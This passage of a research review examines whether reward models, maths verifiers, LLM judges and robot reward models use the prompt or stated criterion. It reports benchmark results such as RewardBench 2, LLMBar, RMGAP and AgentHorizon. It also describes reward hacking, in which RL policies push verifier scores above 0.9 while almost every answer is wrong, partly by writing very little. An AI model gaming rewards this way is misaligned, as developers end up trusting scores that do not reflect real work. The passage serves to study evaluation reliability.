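The difference averaged −0.068 for successes (0.679 − 0.747) and +0.017 for wrong-object failures (0.619 − 0.602). A robot trained on this difference would get more reward for opening the wrong drawer than the right one.

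Reversing the score's sign would rank these two outcomes correctly most of the time. However, a developer would have to label attempts to discover this, and would have no reason to expect the reversed score to work for another pair of objects.

### Putting the other objects back

The fix that worked changes the video instead of the command. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames and moved every object the command did not name back to its starting pose. They left the robot and the named object as they were, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer with the original command. If the robot had pulled open the upper drawer when the command did not name it, the new frames showed the same arm movement with that drawer still closed.

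This lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the growth rule no longer predicted an increase.

Training on the re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on the completion signal produced. On the Franka robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the ordinary Robometer policies. Success rates were similar. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and there were no more wrong-object failures.

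To rule out an effect of rendering, the team rendered the frames again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, also failed. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the 88 original successes, so nearly all of them would have earned no reward under this rule, and successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

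Re-rendering needs no outcome labels or further training of the reward model, but it does need a simulator that can restore and redraw each scene, and a reliable list of the objects the command names. That list supplies the information that Robometer fails to extract from the text. The repaired reward works because the simulator now keeps track of the drawers; Robometer itself is no better at telling them apart.

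If the simulator already records every object's position, a developer could often write a direct test of success instead of re-rendering. The completion signal worked just as well here. Re-rendering is more useful when there are many tasks, since listing the named objects is usually easier than defining success for each task.

The method would probably not suit commands that require the robot to move unnamed objects, such as clearing a path to a shelf. It also would not catch mistakes with the right object, such as putting a named cup in the wrong place, because the named object stays where the robot left it.

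Where outcome labels are available, a small classifier can do the same job. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled drawer attempts and used its estimate of success as the reward. From the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points. Wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. Multiplying the classifier's estimate by Robometer's score gave no detectable further benefit. However, such a classifier works only for the task it was trained on, and the main reason to use a general reward model is to avoid labelling attempts for every new task.

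## Do language reward models and verifiers use the prompt?

Most of the chat reward models tested so far use the prompt. They score a response far lower under a different prompt than under its own. Maths verifiers vary more. Several choose good solutions almost as well with the question deleted, and at least one often gives a solution the same high score under an unrelated question. Both kinds are less reliable when a response nearly fulfils the prompt but misses part of it.

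### Choosing maths solutions without the question

Xu and colleagues tested four maths verifiers on problems ranging from school arithmetic (the GSM8K dataset) to olympiad questions. Two came from the AI company Skywork and two from RLHFlow, an open research project. The researchers drew 32 solutions to each question and measured how much the scores changed when they deleted the question, paired the solution with a different question, or replaced the question's numbers with random ones. They also tested removing the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

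Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. But scores can change without affecting which solution scores highest, so the team also used the verifiers to pick the best of several solutions to each question. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four datasets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions for the Skywork verifiers, and the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B wrote those for the RLHFlow verifiers.

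| Verifier | No selection | With the question | Question deleted | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| RLHFlow outcome verifier, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RLHFlow process verifier, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question lowered accuracy with the smaller Skywork verifier by only 0.4 points. But this verifier added just 2.1 points in the first place, so even choosing at random would have lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The 0.4-point drop is also an average over four datasets, two where accuracy fell and two where it rose. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the verifier chose three more correct solutions without the question than with it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

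Removing the question can make a larger difference with solutions from Llama-3.2-1B. The RLHFlow outcome verifier raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so it kept 71 per cent of its benefit. The other three verifiers kept between 77 and 93 per cent. These verifiers can therefore choose fairly well from the solutions alone, but the question still helps. It may help more with a weak model's solutions because weak models more often misread the question or drop a condition, and a verifier needs the question to detect those errors.

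### What happens with the wrong question

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that other researchers have overstated the role of understanding the question. The last column of the table is evidence against a strong version of that conclusion. A verifier that ignored the question would choose equally well when given the wrong one, but three of the four lost nearly all of their benefit, or more than all of it. A good verifier would also lose its benefit, because no solution answers an unrelated question. It should score them all low and choose between them almost at random.

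Changing the numbers moved the smaller Skywork verifier's scores more than shuffling did, especially on GSM8K. This would not happen unless the verifier compared the solution with the question. The team measured only the size of each change, not its direction, which shows sensitivity but not grounding. However, most GSM8K solutions were probably correct and scored high to begin with, so large changes were probably decreases.

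Oddly, shuffling had the smaller effect. A correct solution becomes wrong in either case, so a good verifier should lower its score by about the same amount. Perhaps this verifier checks whether the numbers in the solution match those in the question, but relies more on the solution alone when the question and solution have nothing in common.

Deleting the question may have little effect because it leaves no mismatch to detect and because solutions often restate the question. Xu and colleagues removed the question and the first half of the solution in separate tests. Removing both at once would help show how much the verifiers rely on the solution's restatement of the question.

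These verifiers can often rank solutions without the question because many errors are visible in the solution, but they do use the question when they have it. The experiments don't show whether they would reject a coherent solution that ignores one of the question's conditions, such as the discount in the earlier ticket problem.

### Two verifiers with different blind spots

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar shuffling test on the larger Skywork verifier and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process verifier from Alibaba. Both give scores between 0 and 1. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 when a solution came with an unrelated question, which is consistent with the earlier experiment, where it lost nearly all its benefit. Qwen's scores mostly stayed high.

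The difference may come from what the two verifiers learned to predict. Skywork estimates the probability that the solution will succeed, while Qwen looks for the first wrong step, and the team scored each solution by Qwen's lowest step score. A solution to another question may have no step that looks wrong if every line follows from the one before.

The results differed when Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. Qwen's score fell by almost the full range for some of these solutions but hardly moved for many others, and Skywork penalised them less overall. Rewording or padding the solution changed either verifier's score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. A developer therefore can't infer from one verifier's results that another uses the question, and a verifier that is good at finding false steps may not check which problem the solution is for.

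### Chat responses under other prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested chat reward models with the most extensive set of prompt changes. The table gives the range of the fall in score across their six main models, in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and the prompts came from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. The next column gives the share of responses that scored higher under their own prompt than under every alternative.

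| Alternative prompts | Average fall in score | Own prompt scores highest (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.09 to 3.65 | 88 to 99 | 20 |
| Four prompts with the most similar wording | 1.19 to 3.38 | 90 to 98 | 20 |
| Three related tasks | 1.08 to 2.55 | 94 to 97 | 25 |
| A broader question that includes the original | 0.67 to 1.19 | 90 to 95 | 50 |
| A narrower question within the original | 0.70 to 1.29 | 69 to 79 | 50 |

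The models clearly use the prompt. Paraphrasing the original prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, while replacing it with a related task lowered each model's scores by roughly 8 to 15 times as much. Bradley-Terry training lets scores shift by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which can inflate such results. That shift doesn't explain the first row, because a fixed reply scored highest under the original prompt only 19 to 21 per cent of the time, about chance.

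Results were similar on HelpSteer, an older dataset, where the team tested 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, including three prompted judges. Scores fell by 1.19 to 3.95 standard deviations under random prompts, and the original prompt gave the higher score 86 to 99 per cent of the time. Tulu-3-8B-RM had the smallest fall on both datasets, about a third as large as those of the other main models. It still gave 88 per cent of responses a higher score with the original prompt.

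Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared how much a model's score depended on the response with how much it depended on whether the response was paired with its own prompt. The pairing had 4 to 18 times the effect of the response. However, most of the prompts in that analysis were unrelated to the response or had no specific content, so the figure mainly reflects how strongly the models penalise irrelevance and is weaker evidence of how they choose between two relevant answers.

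The last two rows of the table come closer to that problem. A response to the original question answers only part of the broader question, so its score should fall, and it did for at least 90 per cent of responses. The fall was between about a fifth and a half as large as under random prompts, which is reasonable for a partial answer. The right result is less clear for the narrower question. For example, an answer about a museum's opening hours and ticket prices also answers a question about the prices alone, but includes details the user didn't ask for. The lower win rate of 69 to 79 per cent is therefore not necessarily a fault.

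Earlier turns of a conversation also affect the score. Keeping only the user's last message moved the score of the final response by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models. Some movement is appropriate because a message such as "make it shorter" makes little sense without the text it refers to. But these figures combine rises and falls, so they don't show whether the models used the earlier turns correctly.

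Models can also react to parts of the prompt that don't matter. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text or typing errors to prompts and measured how confident 26 reward models and judges were in the better of two responses. On chat prompts, a meaningless web link significantly reduced confidence for 13 of the 26, a random username for 12, and typing errors for 11. The free constant can't have caused these drops, because both responses share a prompt.

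Zang and colleagues found that the models were steadier on maths and code. They treat this as robustness, but it could also mean that the models used the prompt less. The same explanation is possible for the robot reward models that were stable under rewording.

### Is the quality of the response enough?

A reward model may rarely need the prompt. In best-of-N sampling and most preference data, the responses being compared share a prompt, and nearly all address it. They differ mainly in factual accuracy, reasoning and clarity, so a reward model that neglects the prompt might still rank them well by scoring quality alone.

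*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) provides some support for the premise. In its preference data, chosen and rejected responses were both close in meaning to the prompt. But simple measures of quality did little to separate them. Longer responses won slightly more often, positive wording made almost no difference, and polite phrases were about equally common in both groups. If quality alone is enough, the model must rely on something more substantial than these features.

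The maths results fit the defence fairly well, since the verifiers kept most of their benefit without the question, but the chat results do not. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness, and measured how closely each model's scores followed the ratings within a prompt. They then repeated the measurement with every prompt replaced by the same generic instruction, and again with random wrong prompts. A value of 0.39 means that if one response's rating is one standard deviation higher than that of another response to the same prompt, its score is on average 0.39 standard deviations higher.

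| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic instruction | Random wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

With the generic instruction, every model's agreement with the ratings fell by more than half, and two models clearly favoured the responses that people had rated lower. This may be because a detailed answer to a specific question looks stranger after "Please respond." than a vague answer does. On HelpSteer2, agreement also fell for all six models but stayed positive, at 0.07 to 0.23 with the generic instruction. Tulu again changed least, from 0.30 to 0.23.

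These results seem to conflict with the prompt swap by Mao and colleagues, but that test used a different model and measured the gaps between scores, not their agreement with human ratings. The variation in the table is another reason not to generalise from one model.

The table may understate how well a model could rank chat responses by quality alone, because a generic instruction is an unusual input for these models. A model trained only on responses might do better. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these six models need the prompt for much of their accuracy, but weaker evidence that any scorer would need it.

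### Where quality alone fails

A near-miss answer is a good answer to a slightly different request, such as the £96 solution to the ticket problem. Sampled solutions to a clear question may include few near misses, so a verifier can do well on a benchmark without being able to detect them.

Unusual requests cause a related problem because the best response may look poor by general standards. A teacher writing a quiz might ask for three plausible but false explanations of the tides. A reward model that scores responses on factual correctness regardless of the prompt would give true explanations a higher score. Such requests are rare in most test sets, so errors on them have little effect on average accuracy.

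RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, includes a test of precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. The model has to pick the right response out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The six main models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested scored between 30 and 49 per cent. On another part, which tests whether a model picks good, on-topic answers to general questions, the same six scored between 51 and 97 per cent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 96 per cent on that part but only 49 per cent on precise instructions.

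A low score on precise instructions means that a large fall in score under a random prompt is a poor guide to whether a model can enforce a small requirement. The model may not have ignored the instructions, though, because language models have trouble counting letters and words.

Strong optimisation makes rare near misses matter more. Suppose 2 per cent of the responses to a prompt are polished answers to a different question, and a reward model that ignores the prompt scores them above everything else. The chance that one of these near misses wins is 8 per cent with four samples, 28 per cent with 16 and over 99 per cent with 256. Xu and colleagues tested selection from at most 16 samples, so their results provide little evidence about heavier use of the same verifiers.

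Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes what the policy writes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with a verifier's score as the only reward. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1 while fewer than 4 per cent of the answers were correct. The problems were probably too hard for the model to learn to solve, but a sound verifier would have given its wrong answers low scores.

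With the Qwen verifier as the reward, the policy learned to avoid errors by writing very little. This is consistent with a verifier that checks for false steps but not whether the text answers the question. With a Skywork verifier, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Prompt neglect is a less likely explanation in this case, because shuffling the questions strongly affected the scores from Skywork's larger verifier. A verifier that can detect a mismatched question may still reward incorrect answers when the question matches.

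## Do judges follow the stated criterion or their own default preference?

A judge often receives both the task given to the responder, such as a request for an essay, and a criterion for judging, such as a preference for historical evidence. It can recognise which task a response answers and still rank responses by its default preference, the ranking it gives without a criterion. Most judges respond to a criterion, but they often fail to reverse their ranking when the criterion opposes their default.

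The experiments in the previous section mostly changed the task. Testing whether a judge follows the stated criterion requires keeping the task and the responses fixed and changing only the criterion. A judge could pass the earlier tests by marking down off-topic answers, yet rank the responses the same way whether the developer asks for the briefest or the most thorough one.

### A polished answer to a different instruction

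An early test for this problem is LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues published in 2023 in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 items, each with an instruction and two responses, only one of which follows the instruction. About three quarters of the items are adversarial. For many of these, the team found a similar instruction and used a polished response to it as the wrong answer. The right answer came from a weaker model, so it often looked worse, and to choose it a judge has to put following the instruction ahead of a general preference for good writing.

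Experts agreed with each other on 94 per cent of a sample. On the adversarial items, judges based on ChatGPT did worse than guessing, and the best judges, based on GPT-4, scored more than 10 points below the experts. ChatGPT's result is partly due to the test's design, because the team had used ChatGPT to filter out the easier candidates.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested a panel of five open-weight models on LLMBar. The panel's majority vote was wrong on 37.1 per cent of items, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even if every error fell on an adversarial item, the error rate on those items would be about 49 per cent, so the panel probably did not do worse than chance on them, unlike ChatGPT.

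Agreement among the judges was a poor sign that they were right. On the half of the items where the vote was least divided, the panel was wrong 31 per cent of the time. Judges that prefer the same kind of response can all make the same mistake. However, these judges had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and none was among the strongest models of 2026, so the result doesn't show how well the best current judges would do.

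### Two reasons to write one essay

Each LLMBar item has one fixed correct response, so a judge can get it right just because its default preference matches. The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets, from Pitis and colleagues, contain over 20,000 combinations of a prompt, a context and a preference between two responses. Every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a judge that always follows its default gets one of the two wrong. The context is a short criterion in one version of the data and a scenario explaining why the user is asking in the other.

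The pineapple-pizza item described earlier has two scenarios and two responses. In one scenario, a student is writing the essay for a nutrition class and needs credible nutritional and historical information. In the other, the student is entering a business competition and has to analyse how a controversial product affects its industry. One response mentions vitamin C and manganese and traces the pizza to Canada in the 1960s. The other discusses sales, menus and supply chains.

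The prompt asked for a five-paragraph essay, but both responses are one short paragraph. Because they share this flaw, it doesn't affect the test. However, each response repeats words from its own criterion, such as "nutritional" or "economic", so a model might choose correctly just by matching vocabulary.

Without any context, every model scored between 49 and 52 per cent, as expected when each response is correct for half the contexts. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with the context.

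| Model | Short criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 74.5 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People, on 100 samples | 97.0 | 95.0 |

These percentages make the models look better at reversing a preference than they are, because a model that never changes its ranking still gets half of them right. Let a be the share of pairs of opposing contexts in which the model is right both times, and b the share in which it is wrong both times. Then

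$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8 per cent on scenarios therefore means that it was right both times in about 50 to 75 per cent of pairs. In up to about half of the pairs, it may have preferred the same response whatever the user needed. The scenarios are probably harder because the model has to work out which qualities matter, so some of these errors may come from failing to infer the criterion rather than from overriding it.

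Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM, an existing reward model, on about 34,000 examples from a general preference dataset and the training parts of both the criteria and scenarios versions. Accuracy rose by 12 points on criteria and 21 points on scenarios. The test prompts were new to the model, but GPT-4 Turbo had written the training and test data in the same way. Multifaceted Bench, which another team built from system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot), is a better check of whether the skill transfers. Accuracy there rose from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent.

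### Asking for the worse response

Pitis and colleagues also tried a blunter criterion, telling the judge that the aim was to collect bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. They applied it to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbot answers. A judge that followed this criterion would agree with people's choices much less often than it did without it. The last column shows what the agreement would have been if the judge had exactly reversed its original verdicts.

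| Model | No criterion (%) | Asked for bad examples (%) | Exact reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1 | 71.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7 | 69.8 | 27.3 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 77.6 | 64.8 | 22.4 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 77.2 | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8 | 35.2 | 22.2 |

The two largest models mostly reversed their preferences. UltraRM and the smaller Llama model barely changed theirs, although both had chosen correctly more than 80 per cent of the time under the short criteria.

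The fine-tuned model followed the short criteria almost perfectly but got only about halfway to a reversal here. The training criteria typically name a quality to look for, such as a formal tone, so the model may have learned to reward that quality without learning to set aside its default preference. A high score on one kind of criterion is therefore weak evidence of how a model will score on another. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

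### A prompt to suit each style

*RMGAP* tests more recent reward models on differences of style. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to one request, written in styles that differ widely in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model read all four responses and wrote a prompt for each, describing a realistic situation in which that response would be the best. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

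The main metric is the percentage of prompts for which the intended response scores strictly higher than each of the other three. Chance is 25 per cent. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would also get 25 per cent, because each response is the right answer for a quarter of the prompts. When the intended response is compared with one other at a time, chance and a fixed ranking both give 50 per cent.

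The best of the 24 configurations chose correctly from the four responses 49.3 per cent of the time, and the median was 37 per cent. Three configurations scored clearly below chance, all of them small general models that scored each response with a whole number from 1 to 10. Ties count as failures, which probably explains much of their shortfall.

The next table compares the strongest dedicated reward model with two large general models. The general models either ranked all four responses together or scored them one at a time. Consistency is the percentage of cases in which the model put the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt.

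| Model and method | Beats one other response (%) | Beats all three (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranked together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked together | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, scored separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scored separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

As with the robot reward models, consistency under rewording is not evidence of grounding, although random rankings would match across three wordings only 0.2 per cent of the time. Both general models became more consistent but less accurate when they scored responses separately. The consistency measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as an inconsistency even if the top response stays the same.

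A low score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a model overrode a criterion. The user's prompt conveys the preference by describing a situation without naming a style, so a model may fail to work out which style the user needs. Some labels may also be debatable, because language models did most of the quality control and people inspected a random fifth of the items. Still, a model that handled style well should score much higher than 49 per cent on responses this different.

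### When the criterion opposes the default

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2025) measured the effect of a model's default preference more directly. Its benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 pairs of responses across nine tasks, including writing text, answering questions about videos and generating images. Annotators wrote the criteria in their own words and marked which response each criterion favoured. In one item, the task is to describe a gardening video, and the criterion is a coherent sequence of events from start to finish.

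The team first asked each model which response it preferred without any criterion. They then gave it the criterion and compared its accuracy on items where its default preference matched the annotators' answer with its accuracy on items where it did not. When the criterion opposed the default, accuracy was 26.3 per cent lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 per cent lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Jin and colleagues do not specify whether these drops are in percentage points or relative. If GPT-4o-mini got 80 per cent right when its default preference matched the stated criterion, a drop of 26.3 points would leave 53.7 per cent, while a relative drop would leave 59.0 per cent. Either would be a large effect. Both models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current judges.

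The comparison may also exaggerate how often the models override the criterion. It sorts items by whether the model's default disagrees with the annotators, and a model is more likely to disagree where the annotators made a mistake or the answer is unclear. Even a judge that followed every criterion would be less accurate on those items. Preference reversals largely avoid this problem because the same two responses appear with each one as the correct answer.

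### Reversing the rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks a response against, often marking each as satisfied or violated. If a criterion is reversed and the response stays the same, the verdict should often reverse too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. They had one language model reverse the criteria and another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge the responses.

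Reversing the criterion flipped the judge's verdict in only 16.8 per cent of cases for responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2 per cent for those written by a Llama model. Bagaria and colleagues treat every other case as an inconsistency, but an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both a criterion that requires the right dose of a drug and the reversed one that requires a wrong dose. The judge marked both versions as violated in 82.4 per cent of the Gemma cases and 64.7 per cent of the Llama cases, and some of those verdicts may have been correct. It marked both as satisfied, which is much harder to defend, in only 0.8 and 3.1 per cent respectively.

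A second experiment gives clearer evidence against this judge. The team kept the criterion fixed and generated one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge got both responses right in 37.7 per cent of the 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4 per cent and got both wrong in 17.8 per cent. Its accuracy was therefore about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team checked the responses by hand, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. The judge is a small, older model, and stronger ones could do much better.

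Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. For four sets of responses, its accuracy was between 80 and 88 per cent when satisfied and violated criteria counted equally. This predictability isn't a fault in itself, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, but it means a judge could agree with human graders fairly often just by marking as violated the criteria that responses usually fail.

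A judge's default preference can also affect its verdict when the rubric doesn't determine which response is better. For example, one response may be safer and the other more concise, while the rubric lists both qualities without saying how much each counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges still pick a winner in such cases. In 577 of them, the judge made the same unsupported choice when the order of the responses changed, and it always chose the response that met more of the criteria, although the test had ruled out deciding that way. The judge didn't override a criterion in these cases, since no choice would have contradicted the rubric. But a developer who sees only the verdict can't tell that the judge used a rule of its own.

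### Judges of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a computer for a person by clicking, typing and switching between applications. Its judge reads the person's instruction and a long series of screenshots, then decides whether the agent did what was asked, so the task and the criterion are almost the same. The default preference the judge has to overcome is to accept any series of screenshots that looks competent and complete.

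*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with swapped instructions. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out both. Pairing each recording with the other instruction produced 850 examples in which a person competently did something slightly different from the request. In one 115-step recording, the person drew, coloured and exported a logo with a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, and all the later steps looked right.

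The table gives results for some of the judges on the benchmark's harder part. A judge that accepted everything or rejected everything would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Judge | Accepted a matching recording (%) | Rejected a swapped one (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, all at once | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
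| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.5, all at once | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B, with tools | 70.5 | 28.2 | 49.4 |

Judges with tools could search the recording and choose which screenshots to open, while the others received the whole recording in a single request. Tools helped GPT-5.5 but not Qwen, whose balanced accuracy with tools was 70.4 per cent.

The best judges used the instruction, since they rejected most swapped recordings and accepted most matching ones. Gemma did no better than a judge that ignored the instruction. Qwen and Gemini had almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen missed 38.5 per cent of the mismatches, while Gemini rejected a third of the matching recordings. Qwen's errors would be a serious problem if a developer used its verdicts as a reward.

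These figures come from examples chosen for their difficulty. Lù and colleagues had three other models judge every recording eight times and put an example in the harder part if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. Only 48 of the 301 mismatches there miss the main objective. Most of the rest complete it with an unwanted side effect or follow a plausible misreading of the request. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with tools had balanced accuracies of 92.6 and 94.6 per cent. Human reviewers could not resolve their concerns about 327 recordings that were supposed to match their instruction, and the team left those pairings out.

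As with robot videos, a judge can do well on tests that use ordinary recordings while neglecting details of the instruction, if most failures are visible without them. On one such test, AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues), which used 1,302 attempts by web agents, fewer than 70 per cent of the attempts accepted by each judge were real successes. In the later paper *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report much better results for their own system, which agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other.

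### When a judge should resist

Following the criterion is not always right. In one Omni-RewardBench example, a user asks how to find the password to a neighbour's wifi network, and the criterion favours the response that more strongly discourages this. If a developer reversed that criterion and used the scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot would learn to help people break into wifi networks. Many people would want the judge to keep its default preference in that case, or when a criterion rewards false medical advice.

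This defence is weaker when the score is only a measurement. A safety team may need to find and remove the most harmful response in a dataset. A judge that returns its usual ranking without flagging it misleads the team. Declining to judge would be better, because the team would know that the judge had not applied the criterion.

A test of criterion-following can avoid this issue by making both criteria reasonable and both responses acceptable. For example, one criterion might favour an essay on the economics of pizza and the other an essay on its nutrition, and either choice is harmless. *RMGAP* uses safety prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, and discards items in which any response is a refusal. It also checks maths answers and runs code to ensure that the responses differ in style but are all correct.

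Reversing an existing rubric offers less protection. Many HealthBench criteria describe good medical practice, so their opposites may reward bad advice. A judge that won't endorse that advice could look as if it failed to read the criterion. A tester who needs such items can ask which response meets the criterion rather than which is better, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

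## Does training on mismatched instructions fix robot reward models?

Training on mismatched instructions partly fixes robot reward models. It teaches them to detect when a video shows a quite different task from the instructed one. But RoboReward and Robometer, which were trained this way, still make many mistakes when the video and the instruction differ in a single detail, such as which object the robot should move.

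The method, negative-instruction augmentation, adds training examples that pair a video with an instruction the robot did not carry out and gives them low scores. The videos usually come from demonstrations, so developers get examples of failure without recording failed attempts.

### One video, several commands

Lee and colleagues used this method to train RoboReward. Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. They compare their approach to hindsight experience replay, an older method that relabels failed attempts as successes by replacing the original goal with one the robot happened to reach. RoboReward's training does the reverse, changing the goal so that a success becomes a failure.

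Take the earlier example of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. The procedure has six steps.

1. The video stays the same, and its original command gets the top grade of 5.
2. GPT-5 mini, a general vision-language model, looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans a new command for each grade from 1 to 4. Each command must refer to visible objects and ask for something that was not already true at the start. The video must also come closer to fulfilling it than the command one grade below.
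4. A smaller language model writes the commands, such as those to put the pepper on the shelf or clean the pot.
5. GPT-5 mini checks the commands against the grades. If they are inconsistent, it rejects them and the process starts again.
6. The reward model trains on the video with each command, learning to predict the grade.

A model that ignores the command cannot fit these examples, because it has to give the video the same grade under all five commands. The best single grade is 3, which is wrong by 1.2 grades on average.

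Lee and colleagues also made failure examples by clipping, which means ending the video early and keeping the command. A clip that stops as the gripper reaches the pepper gets a low grade because it shows little progress. Training on clips teaches the model to recognise unfinished work, but the model can do this without using the command, because the frames alone can show that the robot stopped halfway.

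The finished dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training. The full dataset includes the original demonstrations and 9,337 attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' real successes and failures, so relabelling and clipping produced fewer than 45,000 examples.

### What RoboReward gained

Lee and colleagues trained two versions of RoboReward, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared both with 20 general models, all from 2025 or earlier, on a benchmark of 2,831 examples. The benchmark's task descriptions did not appear in the training data, and a person checked every grade. The table shows the average distance from the correct grade for some of the models, so lower is better.

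| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward was trained from the two Qwen models. Training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's error by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures are real.

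GPT-5 mini may rank second partly because it helped build the benchmark, by planning the commands and checking the grades. On RoboArena, where people set the scores, it ranks fifth of the 22 models, behind the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. The human check removes clear mistakes from the benchmark, but it may not remove every advantage for a model that interprets the rubric as GPT-5 mini does.

The team then retrained the smaller model without some of the generated failures.

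| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
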